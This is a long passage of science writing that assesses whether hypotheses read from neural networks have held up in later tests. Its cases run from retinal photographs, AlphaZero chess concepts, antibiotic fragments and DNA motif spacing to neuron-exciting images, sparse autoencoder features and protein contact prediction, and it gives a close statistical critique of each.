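Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's, which eye doctors normally cannot do. One earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million images, reached an AUROC of 0.97. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained one on only 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, some from a public collection and some from Vancouver General Hospital. It reached AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on unseen photographs from the two sources.

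Heat maps showed that the network relied most on the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they did not show how these areas differed between men and women. So the researchers altered photographs to make the network classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The researchers used these pictures to write 14 hypotheses, each stating what to measure and in which direction men and women should differ, for example that men's vessels have more branches, or that the area around the disc is darker in men.

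They made the measurements with separate software for outlining discs and vessels, so the sex-predicting network was not used in the scoring. They first tested the hypotheses on 100 new photographs, then tested those that passed on 400 more, with a correction for testing several at once. The table gives the differences between men and women in standard deviations. A minus sign means the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

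| Measurement | First test (100 images) | Second test (400 images) | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Passed |
| Number of branching points and endpoints | 0.98 | 0.30 | Passed |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Passed |
| Area of optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | Failed |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Passed |
| Vessel coverage, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | Failed |
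| Radius of the vessel-free central zone | 0.55 | −0.02 | Failed |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | −0.05 | Failed |
| Darkness around optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Passed |

Without the second test, Delavari and colleagues would have reported four differences that nearly vanished in the larger sample, and would have greatly overstated most of the rest. Effects selected in a small test normally shrink somewhat when retested, but the difference in branches fell by more than three standard errors, which is a lot for chance and selection alone. The two sets of photographs may have differed in some other way, such as image quality.

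Two of the five passes were narrow, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 for vessel length and 0.048 for coverage of the upper outer quarter. The p-values correspond to one-sided tests, which is reasonable for hypotheses that name a direction. The tests treated all 500 images as separate cases, although they came from only 367 patients, so some people contributed both eyes. Even a modest correction for this could raise both p-values above 0.05. Ten of the 14 p-values from the first test are also below 0.05, not nine as the article reports. Of those ten measures, only vessel coverage of the macula, the central part of the retina, was left out of the second test.

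Next, the researchers tried teaching the differences to people. Twenty-six ophthalmologists looked at pairs of photographs and correctly picked the man's eye 52% of the time. After about 15 minutes of training they were right 66% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved by the same amount. The training combined a description of the new features with 50 practice pairs on which participants learned the right answer. They could have picked up other cues from the practice, so the improvement doesn't show that the described features were responsible. A second group that did the practice without the description would have helped to separate the effects of the description and the practice.

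All the test photographs came from the Vancouver hospital, which had also supplied a third of the network's training and development images. A difference in how that hospital photographs men and women could therefore have shown up in both tests. It is also unclear how much the network was needed. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that used known clinical measurements, including colour near the optic disc and the paths of vessels, to identify the sex of young adults with an AUROC of 0.78. That is slightly higher than the network's score in Vancouver, although the people were different and the earlier researchers had tried about 40 measurements without correcting for how many they tried.

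The five differences may apply only to healthy eyes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, heat maps for women with diabetic retinopathy mostly highlighted the macula, while those for men highlighted the optic disc and outer vessels. This is another hypothesis from heat maps, and testing it would require measuring the eyes.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

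Filan complained that nobody had learned anything new about Go from the inside of a superhuman program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to learn something new about chess this way. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, using a network to judge positions and a search to look ahead.

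The researchers represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered, and looked for the *v* with the smallest total size that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activity along the worse one. A direction that satisfies this is always at least as strong in the better line, so it may represent something that AlphaZero is aiming for. (They reversed the inequality to find things that it avoids.) They started from positions on which an earlier and a later version of AlphaZero disagreed, since the later version had presumably learned something in between.

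Most of the directions were not useful. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero had not yet learned but could learn from examples. They also required each concept to be easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than on human games, which they took as a sign that the concept was new to people.

The researchers hypothesized that strong human players could learn these concepts from examples and apply them to new positions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles in which the correct answer was AlphaZero's move, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last stage and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

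In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

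| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because players gain or lose whole puzzles, and no set of whole numbers that fits the published counts has a standard error below about 0.32. At 0.32 the gain would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported error implies.

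The players probably did improve, but it is less clear what they learned. The weaker version of AlphaZero was taught with either concept examples or random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the concept examples worked better. The researchers made no such comparison with the grandmasters, who all studied the selected concepts. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they look for such moves anyway. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each player on another player's concepts. If scores had risen equally on both, that would have meant the players had learned something general about how AlphaZero plays.

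Every part of the test also depended on AlphaZero. The puzzles were chosen using the concept direction, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is usually a good standard, but the scores measure only agreement with AlphaZero. Checking the positions with an unrelated chess engine would have shown whether the grandmasters' new moves were better.

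### How independent was each test?

| Study | Source of the hypothesis | Source of the test cases | What decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 81 people in one Oxford study | 25 people in another cohort | Clinical diagnosis |
| Mug shots | Arrests in one county | Other people arrested in that county, some later | Judges' recorded decisions |
| Retina | Photographs from a public collection and one hospital | Other patients at that hospital | Patients' recorded sex |
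| Chess | AlphaZero's games and search | New positions that fitted the same concepts | AlphaZero's move |

The Alzheimer's test used the most independent cases, because the blood came from a separate cohort. It was also the smallest test, and its published account gives the least assurance that nobody adjusted the analysis after seeing the test results. The locked data in the mug-shot study, by contrast, were well protected from the researchers but came from the same courts as the rest of the study's data, so a local habit of Mecklenburg judges would appear in both.

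How much it matters that a finding is tested in a new population depends on the claim. The locked cases are close to an ideal test of the claim that judges in this county jail fewer well-groomed defendants, which is the best supported claim in these four studies. The same cases would be weak support for a claim about judges in general. A blood test for Alzheimer's is of little use unless it works in other hospitals, so testing it in a different cohort was essential, but 25 people are too few to settle whether it does.

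None of the tests shows that looking inside a network is a better way to find hypotheses than other methods. Goodfire compared two signals, fragment length and methylation, rather than two ways of finding signals. An analyst who knew the cancer research could have tried fragment length without looking inside Pleiades. Ludwig and Mullainathan came closest by showing that neither earlier psychology nor people's own guesses accounted for what the network had picked up.

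The retina and chess studies show more about how often readouts fail, because they report a result for every hypothesis or concept they tested on people. Nine of the 14 retinal hypotheses did not pass both tests, and 5 of the 13 chess concepts brought no improvement.

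## What happened when readouts were tested in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, researchers can intervene, whereas they have to take patients, court records and photographs of eyes as they find them. Chemists have tried intervening on parts of molecules that a network associated with killing bacteria, and biologists on DNA patterns that a network associated with protein binding. Neuroscientists have used networks to make pictures that they then tested on the neurons of mice and monkeys, although those experiments test the networks' predictions more than anything found inside the networks.

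### Which part of a molecule kills bacteria?

In 2023 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* in *Nature*. Wong and Collins (2023) summarise the work in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*. The team tested whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis, and whether it killed three types of human cell. They used the results to train graph networks, in which atoms are the points and bonds are the links, and then used the networks to score about 12 million compounds.

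To find out what a high score depended on, the team used a program that repeatedly removed atoms and bonds from a molecule and used the network to score what was left. If a small fragment kept most of the score, the team called it the compound's "rationale". Several compounds with the same rationale made up a possible new class of antibiotic.

| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Laboratory measurements for training | 39,312 |
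| Scored by the networks | 12,076,365 |
| Left after filters for predicted activity, low toxicity, novelty and suitability as a drug | 3,646 |
| Searched for rationales | 380 |
| Tested in the laboratory | 283 |
| Studied in detail, with one shared rationale | 2 |
| Effective in mice | 1 |

The rationale, written as a chemical structure, is a hypothesis that compounds containing this fragment tend to stop *S. aureus* growing. The *Nature* paper reports that the active compounds were concentrated in the classes suggested by rationales, and Wong and Collins say the approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries. Lynn Silver, an outside expert, thought the approach might well improve the odds of finding new classes compared with random screening.

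Beating random screening is weak evidence for the readout, because the network's scores could do so even if the rationales meant nothing. A better test would compare compounds that contain the fragment with compounds that scored just as highly but lack it. For a stronger test, chemists could alter only the fragment in a working compound.

The choice of one class for detailed study also needs care, because a class can succeed by chance. Suppose one in ten high-scoring compounds works, regardless of which fragment it contains. If results were independent, two compounds sharing a meaningless rationale would both work 1% of the time. Among 40 such pairs, the chance that both compounds worked in at least one pair would be 33%. Compounds that share a fragment usually resemble each other in other ways too, which makes such coincidences more likely.

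The later experiments avoid that problem because they produced new measurements of compounds the team had already chosen. Both compounds worked against bacteria resistant to several drugs, including MRSA, the strains of *S. aureus* that methicillin and related antibiotics no longer kill. One reduced MRSA in mice with skin infections and in mice with thigh infections, which are hard to treat. These results are good evidence about the compound but weaker evidence about the fragment, since another part of the compound's structure could have produced the effect.

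The networks also had no information about what the compounds do inside a bacterium. The team used the rationale to guide their search, but they needed experiments to find that the two compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

### Spacing rules in DNA

Cells control their genes partly with transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA patterns called motifs. Biologists already knew the motifs for many of these proteins, but were much less sure whether the distance between two motifs mattered. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. They mapped each one's binding sites to the nearest base (a single letter of DNA), then trained a network called BPNet to predict the maps from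 sequences of 1,000 bases.

On three chromosomes left out of training, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62 between predicted and measured amounts, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments.

The attribution method, DeepLIFT, divides the network's output among the bases of the input. It compares the output for a real sequence *x* with the output for a blank reference *r*, and assigns each base a contribution *c* so that

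*f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …

BPNet predicts binding at every position in a profile. To get one score for each base, the researchers added up its contributions to all these predictions, giving more weight to positions where the network predicted more binding. A second program collected the stretches of DNA with high scores and grouped similar ones into motifs.

Around the Nanog motif, the contributions rose and fell about every 10.5 bases. The DNA helix makes a full turn in roughly that distance, so sites 10.5 or 21 bases apart face the same way. The bases responsible, mostly As and Ts, contributed a lot where they occurred but were not unusually common near Nanog motifs, which may be why methods that look for unusually common patterns had missed them.

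The researchers then ran experiments on the network. They put motif A into random DNA and recorded the predicted height of its binding peak, *h*(A). They added motif B at a distance *d* and recorded the new height, *h*(AB), so that the effect of B on A at that distance was

*h*(AB) / *h*(A)

Nanog bound more strongly when another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif was nearby, especially within 35 bases, and the effect again rose and fell with the turns of the helix. A Nanog motif, however, did not strengthen Sox2 binding. A combined motif for Oct4 and Sox2 strengthened the binding of other factors from as far as 150 bases away. That is about the length of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, the protein spool on which cells store their DNA.

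Avsec and colleagues found the same preferred distances between Nanog motifs in the mouse genome, and stronger Nanog binding at those distances. This agreement shows that the pattern was in the data, but the network had been trained on most of those data. Counting distances in a genome can also mislead, because thousands of examples of one spacing could be copies of a single chance arrangement. Of the most common fixed spacings between motifs, 83% came from remnants of ancient viruses that had copied themselves, including their motifs, around the genome.

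### Two edits in one region

To test the rules in living cells, the researchers chose a region with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other, grew three separate cell lines with each edit, and measured binding again.

| Motif disabled | Protein measured | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Sox2 | Peak disappears | Peak disappeared |
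| Sox2 | Nanog | Falls throughout the region | Almost gone near the edit, lower at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | Nanog | Peak disappears, less binding nearby | Peak disappeared, less binding nearby |
| Nanog | Sox2 | Little change | No noticeable change |

All four results agreed with the predictions, but two were easy to predict, since anyone would expect a protein to stop binding at a motif that no longer exists. The effect of each edit on the other protein was a stronger test. Either both proteins depended on the other's motif, neither did, only Nanog did, or only Sox2 did, so a blind guess would be right one time in four. The researchers also had reason to expect the right answer before using the network, because their maps already showed Nanog at Sox2 motifs but no Sox2 at Nanog motifs.

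The region is on chromosome 10, which was not set aside for testing. BPNet's success on the unedited cells therefore adds little evidence, although the edited sequences were new to it. The main text compares the predicted and measured curves but gives no threshold for how closely they had to match.

These edits did not test the most striking claim, that the spacing of 10.5 bases matters, because they disabled motifs without moving them. The two motifs are also about 122 bases apart, much farther than the 35 bases within which the network predicted the strongest effects. The drop in Nanog binding around the disabled Nanog motif fits the short-range part of the rule, but it would also fit a rule in which nearby sites help each other whichever way they face.

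A direct test would insert extra bases between two motifs. Each base turns the helix by 360/10.5, or about 34 degrees:

| Bases inserted | Rotation | Prediction if facing the same way matters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 171° | Large drop in Nanog binding |
| 10 | 343° | Small drop |
| 21 | 720° | Small drop, because of the greater distance |

If distance alone mattered, inserting ten bases between the motifs would do at least as much harm as inserting five, provided the motifs start at a preferred distance and the inserted bases don't create a new motif. Even a clear result wouldn't establish the cause. Avsec and colleagues suggest that Nanog may touch partner proteins on the same side of the DNA, or may prefer the side that faces outwards on a nucleosome.

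### Later edits and designed DNA

In *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2025) tested further predictions in the same kind of cell, using a related network that predicts accessibility, which is how open a stretch of DNA is to other proteins. The network's predictions implied that a motif's effect depends heavily on its neighbours. The predicted effect was larger in natural surroundings than in random DNA, by about 35% for a close match to the combined Oct4–Sox2 motif and about 300% for a poor match.

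A region near the gene *Akr1cl* contains two Sox2 motifs with the same sequence, one close to several other motifs and the other farther away. Scoring motifs by sequence alone would rate the two equally. The network predicted that disabling the one with close neighbours would do more damage, and an experiment confirmed this. Accessibility fell more than threefold when researchers disabled that motif, and slightly but significantly when they disabled the distant one. Disabling the motif with close neighbours also stopped Sox2 from binding to the intact distant motif, but disabling the distant motif did not have the reverse effect.

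They made their other edits in the region that the BPNet team had used. Disabling a poorly matching Oct4–Sox2 motif there significantly reduced accessibility, as predicted. They also edited a Sox2 motif, both alone and together with the Oct4–Sox2 motif, and found that the combined effect of the two motifs was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Weilert and colleagues say that the measured effects in each of these experiments "differed slightly" from the predicted ones. The effects had the predicted directions and order, but without a margin set beforehand it is hard to say whether their sizes were close enough to count as a match. The two studies together edited only two regions. Weilert and colleagues list the small number of regions as a limitation and warn that predictions for several simultaneous changes may be unreliable because such sequences differ from the training data.

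Networks now produce rules like these much faster than anyone can test them by editing cells. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 189 types of human fetal cell and extracted 508 motifs, more than half of them composites of two sites. Only some of the composites appeared to need an exact spacing between the sites. Testing each motif with a single edit in one cell type would take a hundred times as many edits as Weilert and colleagues made.

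*Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* used neural networks to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. The researchers started with random sequences and used the networks to choose one mutation at a time. Ten mutations were usually enough to produce an enhancer that worked in the intended type of fly or human cell. The researchers also interpreted the network at each step and found that most of the chosen mutations destroyed apparent binding sites for repressors, which turn genes down, or created sites for activators, which turn them up.

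The working enhancers show that the network is good at design. They also give some support to the account of repressors and activators, because random DNA would rarely do the same job. But the network chose all ten mutations together, and some may have worked for reasons the account leaves out. Putting a single repressor site back into a finished enhancer would test the account more directly. If the enhancer kept its full strength, the explanation for that mutation would be wrong.

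*Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* (2026) used two networks to design enhancers and tested them in mouse embryos. An embryo is a harder setting than a dish of cells, but the same distinction applies because the experiment still tests the networks' designs.

### Pictures made for neurons

Visual neuroscientists want to know what each neuron responds to, but an animal can look at only so many pictures. A network trained to predict a neuron's responses can score any number of them. It can also be run in reverse to make a picture. A program starts with random pixels *x* and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the predicted response *f*:

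new *x* = *x* + *η* · (∂*f*/∂*x*)

where *η* is a small step size. The program also limits the contrast, since otherwise it could raise the response just by making the picture starker.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Edgar Walker, Fabian Sinz and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They then used a model of these neurons to synthesise the pictures it predicted would excite them most. Neuroscientists commonly describe such neurons as preferring blurred stripes at a particular angle, but many of the synthesised pictures contained more complicated shapes. The same neurons responded significantly more strongly to the synthesised pictures than to control pictures.

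Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo set a harder target in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They tried to push the activity at each recording site in monkey V4, an area further along the visual pathway, above the highest level that natural images had produced. They succeeded at 68% of sites, and activity typically rose about 40% above that level. They also tried to excite one site while keeping others quiet, but succeeded less completely.

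Both experiments were risky in Popper's sense, because the pictures were unlike those used for training and a network that had merely memorised responses to familiar images would probably have failed. The experiments also produced claims that can be tested without the network. Anyone recording from the same neuron can show it the complicated shape and the stripes and see which one it responds to more strongly.

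But the claim is about what a neuron responds to, and researchers could produce it from the network's output without needing to know how the network worked.

In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a large group of networks that predicted the responses of V4 neurons in macaques about 50% more accurately than the usual models. They then compressed the group into small models, one per neuron, with 5,000 times fewer weights and about the same accuracy. To test the small models, they made pictures that the models predicted would strongly excite a neuron, and pairs of similar pictures predicted to affect it very differently. Recordings from V4 neurons matched these predictions.

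The models were small enough to study step by step. Models of different neurons began with much the same filters, which detect simple features of the picture, and differed mainly in how they combined the filters' outputs. In one model that responded to dots, the researchers traced simple calculations that could pick out a dot from other shapes. They proposed that real V4 neurons may work the same way.

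This proposal fully qualifies as a readout, and it leads to predictions about the brain that were not explicit in the original networks. If it is right, neurons with different preferences should share many inputs, and blocking some of those inputs should change their preferences in ways the small models can predict. Showing more pictures that excite the neurons would be a weak test, because the large group and the small models already predict responses about equally well, and accuracy alone can't determine which calculation the brain uses.

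Serre and Pavlick reach a similar judgement about a more recent network trained on activity in the mouse visual cortex. Its weights contain information about the neurons' types, shapes and connections, which partly agrees with the anatomy. Serre and Pavlick think this falls well short of showing how the circuits compute. They also suggest a prediction that could be tested in people. Language models often represent a relation, such as "opposite of", as a consistent direction in their internal activity. If the brain does something similar, brain activity should shift in a consistent way between a word and its opposite.

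### How many sparse autoencoder features have been tested?

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to look inside protein and DNA models, but as of December 2026 there appear to be no clear cases of their features being tested in the laboratory. In a clear case, researchers would take a feature from a protein, DNA or cell model, state what it implies about nature, and then make new laboratory measurements to test that claim. Papers in this area come out so often that one or two cases may have escaped notice, but there is certainly no body of such work yet.

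The nearest candidates for a laboratory test involve steering a model by turning a feature up or down. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz, 2025) describes two. One group used features to make ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structures, produce structures with more water-avoiding surfaces. Another used features associated with enzyme activity to steer a model called ZymCTRL towards more active amylases, enzymes that break down starch. The second would be a good laboratory test if researchers made the amylases and compared their activity with suitable controls. The practical successes listed in the paper's conclusion, such as brighter fluorescent proteins, came from methods that retrain the model instead.

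Other researchers have retested features by computer. Evo 2, a large DNA model, has a feature that its developers linked to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA sits inside a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes but included no new experiments on bacteria. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activity scored 0.680. These results show that the label "prophage" is only roughly right.

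Some features would be especially easy to test badly because the model has already been trained on the property they seem to track. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model that had been fine-tuned on measurements of heat stability in nanobodies, small antibodies found in camels and their relatives. The autoencoder was not given the melting temperatures, but the paper points out that its features are still not independent of them. A feature that is strongest in stable nanobodies could therefore just reflect the fine-tuning. Testing it would require new melting temperatures for unrelated nanobodies.

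Laboratories can test proteins in bulk, so a lack of capacity does not explain the shortage. In May 2026 Biohub reported experiments on proteins designed with ESMFold2, its structure-prediction program, to bind five targets important in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36% to 88% of the small binders worked, and 15% to 29% of the antibody-based ones did. Some of the binders for one target, PD-L1, restored signalling in immune cells.

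Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, took these results as a sign that the models have learned to represent biology faithfully. The results are impressive, but the experiments tested the program's output and did not test whether the labels on its features are correct.

A laboratory of that kind could test a feature with little extra work. Suppose an analyst believes that a feature marks something enzymes need to be active. She could have the model generate one set of enzymes with that feature turned up and another with an unrelated feature turned up by the same amount. The laboratory would measure the activity of both sets without knowing which was which. If the true rates of active enzymes were 50% for the first set and 30% for the second, she would need about 93 enzymes in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

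A positive result would show that the feature influences whether the model's designs work. To support a claim about enzymes, the analyst would still have to say what the feature represents, such as a particular pair of amino acids beside the active site, and then change that pair in natural enzymes. Turning up a feature may change fifty amino acids at once, and her label might describe only the changes that don't affect whether the enzyme works.

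### What an edit can show that a cohort can't

The correlation between Sox2 and Nanog binding in unedited cells can't show which protein depends on the other, because correlation is symmetric. Both might also bind because the DNA in that region is already open. Measuring ten thousand more regions would make the correlation more precise but wouldn't settle either question. Similarly, a larger cohort could not show whether judges respond to a defendant's grooming or to something that goes with it.

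Changing two bases separates these explanations because the cells are otherwise nearly identical. At *Akr1cl*, disabling the Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding, but disabling the Nanog motif did not affect Sox2 binding. If open DNA had been responsible for the binding of both proteins, and neither motif had helped to open it, the first edit should not have changed Nanog binding. The edits could disable one motif at a time in the same cells, which made it possible to separate the effects of sequence and surroundings. That would be difficult with records.

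An edit can still give a misleading result, because the two new bases might create a binding site for some other protein, and all three cell lines with that edit would then share the problem. A second edit that disabled the same motif with different bases would help to rule this out. Edits in two regions of one cell type also provide little evidence of how widely a rule applies. A large collection of records is better for that.

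Weilert and colleagues used data from an existing experiment in which other researchers had gradually removed Oct4 from stem cells and measured accessibility across the genome for 15 hours, by which time only 2.5% of the Oct4 remained. A mathematical model based on findings from the network predicted that regions where an Oct4–Sox2 motif had Sox2 and Klf4 motifs nearby would close faster than regions where it stood alone, and they did. This tested the rule in many regions at once, but removing Oct4 for hours also changes other things in the cell, so the intervention was less specific than editing one motif, which leaves the cell's supply of Oct4 unchanged.

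## How well have protein structures read from models matched later experiments?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists have been predicting these shapes from models of protein sequences, and then measuring them, for longer than anyone has tested other readouts. A predicted structure gives a position for every atom, so biologists can compare it with a measured structure to see exactly where the prediction was wrong. The early predictions were lists of contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that are close together in the folded protein but may be far apart along the chain.

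### Contacts from a Potts model

Suppose two touching amino acids have opposite charges that hold them together. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, and a later mutation that reverses the other restores it. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Biologists look for such pairs in an alignment, a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain.

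Correlation alone is a poor guide, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will be correlated too. The Potts model, which comes from physics, separates direct links from indirect ones. It gives every possible sequence a probability:

P(sequence) = (1/*Z*) exp( Σ *h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) )

Here *a*ᵢ is the amino acid at position *i*. The fields *h* describe which amino acids each position favours, and the couplings *J* describe which combinations each pair of positions favours beyond those individual preferences. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The model is much simpler than a neural network, but biologists read contacts from its fitted parameters much as an analyst interprets a network's weights.

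Consider two positions that each hold a positive or a negative amino acid, in an alignment of 100 proteins:

| | Second position positive | Second position negative |
|---|---|---|
| First position positive | 10 | 40 |
| First position negative | 40 | 10 |

If the positions were independent, each cell would hold 25 proteins. The fields are zero by symmetry, and the coupling is +*j* for opposite charges and −*j* for equal ones. Opposite charges are four times as common as equal ones, so e^(2*j*) = 4 and *j* is about 0.69.

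If a third position is linked to the second in the same way but has no direct link to the first, the first and third will have the same charge in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of proteins, although they never touch. A search for correlations would flag this pair. The Potts model accounts for the 68% with the two direct couplings and sets the coupling between the first and third positions to zero.

Real alignments have 20 amino acids and a gap symbol, so each pair of positions has 21 × 21 = 441 couplings. Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues (2012), in *Improved contact prediction in proteins*, reduced these to one score. They first shifted the couplings so that every row and column averaged zero, because different sets of parameters can describe the same probabilities. They then added up the squares of the shifted couplings and took the square root. In the example, the score is √(4 × 0.69²), or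 about 1.39.

Some positions score highly with almost every other position, because of shared ancestry or too few sequences. The average product correction subtracts this background:

corrected score = *S*ᵢⱼ − (*S*ᵢ × *S*ⱼ) / *S*

where *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ are each position's average score and *S* is the average over all pairs. According to *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences* (2017), the subtracted term is what a null model would expect from the two positions' individual properties. If two positions average 0.3 and 0.2, and the overall average is 0.1, the background is 0.6, so a raw score of 0.7 shrinks to 0.1. A pair with a raw score of only 0.5 keeps 0.4 if both of its positions average 0.1, and so ranks higher.

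The last step is to rank the pairs and calculate the precision, which is the share of top-ranked pairs that are in contact in a measured structure. For one family of proteins with 70 positions, all of Ekeberg and colleagues' top 80 pairs were contacts, as were 156 of the top 200 (78%). They chose one of the method's settings using its results on the same 17 families they reported, but this probably inflated the precision very little, since the same value worked best for nearly every family. The method can't find contacts between positions that never vary, because there is no variation to correlate.

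### Models released before the structures

Ekeberg and colleagues checked their predicted contacts against structures that were already known. Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data*, could run a stronger test because their group had earlier published models of 58 protein families with no known structure. The group had made these models with Rosetta, a program that searches for stable folded shapes, using contacts from a Potts model to guide the search. Experimenters later solved structures from six of the families.

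The table gives the agreement on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.5 generally means the same overall fold.

| Protein | Agreement with the later structure |
|---|---|
| Cytochrome bd oxidase | 0.88 |
| Fumarate hydratase | 0.80 |
| Lipoprotein signal peptidase II | 0.70 |
| YddG transporter | 0.70 |
| Fluoride ion transporter | 0.69 |
| Prolipoprotein diacylglyceryl transferase | 0.69 |

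The models had been public well before the structures were solved, and standard methods that look for a similar known structure did not find the right fold for any of the six. The predictions were therefore risky, and all six got the overall fold right. A model that scores 0.7 can still be wrong in many details, and these models left out bound molecules and the surrounding membrane.

The prediction for cytochrome bd oxidase scored best, but the experimental structure it was compared with was also the least independent. The experimental data were too blurred to show how some parts of the chain connected, so the experimenters used a model from Ovchinnikov's group to fill in those parts. Some of the agreement may therefore arise because the prediction influenced the experimental structure.

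In the 2017 study, the researchers extended the method to many more families. The method needs a large and varied set of related sequences, and fewer than 8% of the 5,211 families without a known structure had one. Adding sequences from metagenomes, the mixed DNA of whole microbial communities, raised this to 25%. The researchers produced models for 614 families, 137 of which had folds that nobody had seen before. While they were writing the article, others published structures from five of the 614 families, and all five matched the models with scores of 0.7 or above.

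All eleven predictions succeeded, but that is still compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. Experimenters also hadn't picked the eleven proteins at random, and proteins that are easy to crystallise may be easier to model. A separate check on 81 proteins with recently solved structures is more informative about failures. The calculations settled on a consistent answer for only 42 of them, and 38 of those models scored above 0.6. For three of the other four, the researchers noted that their models fitted the predicted contacts better than the measured structures did. The measured structures could be wrong, but the predicted contacts can't be used to show that, because the predictions are what is being tested.

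Deep learning soon overtook the method. In *Deep learning extends de novo protein modelling coverage of genomes*, Greener, Kandathil and Jones (2019) took under a week to produce confident models for 25% of the protein families without structures.

### Contacts in attention maps

Researchers have to fit a separate Potts model to each protein family, but they can train a protein language model once on millions of sequences from many families. The language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Most such models are transformers, which contain hundreds of small units called attention heads. For every pair of positions, each head calculates how much one position should draw on information from the other. These values form a square table, the same shape as a map of contacts.

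*BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) found attention heads that had specialised in contacts between amino acids, though the models had not been trained on structures. In one model, a single head put 63% of its attention on pairs in contact, which made up only 1.3% of all pairs.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) turned this into a method in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*. They ran a sequence through the model ESM-1b once, collected the attention tables and applied the average product correction to each table. They then weighted the heads using a logistic regression trained on 20 proteins with known structures, and tested the method on 14,842 other proteins. The table shows the precision for pairs at least 24 positions apart, where *L* is the protein's length.

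| Source of the contacts | Top *L* pairs | Top *L*/5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model, same sequences as ESM-1b | 31.3% | 55.5% |
| Potts model, larger alignments | 39.3% | 62.8% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% | 50.0% |
| ESM-1b, regression on 1 protein | 39.2% | 63.0% |
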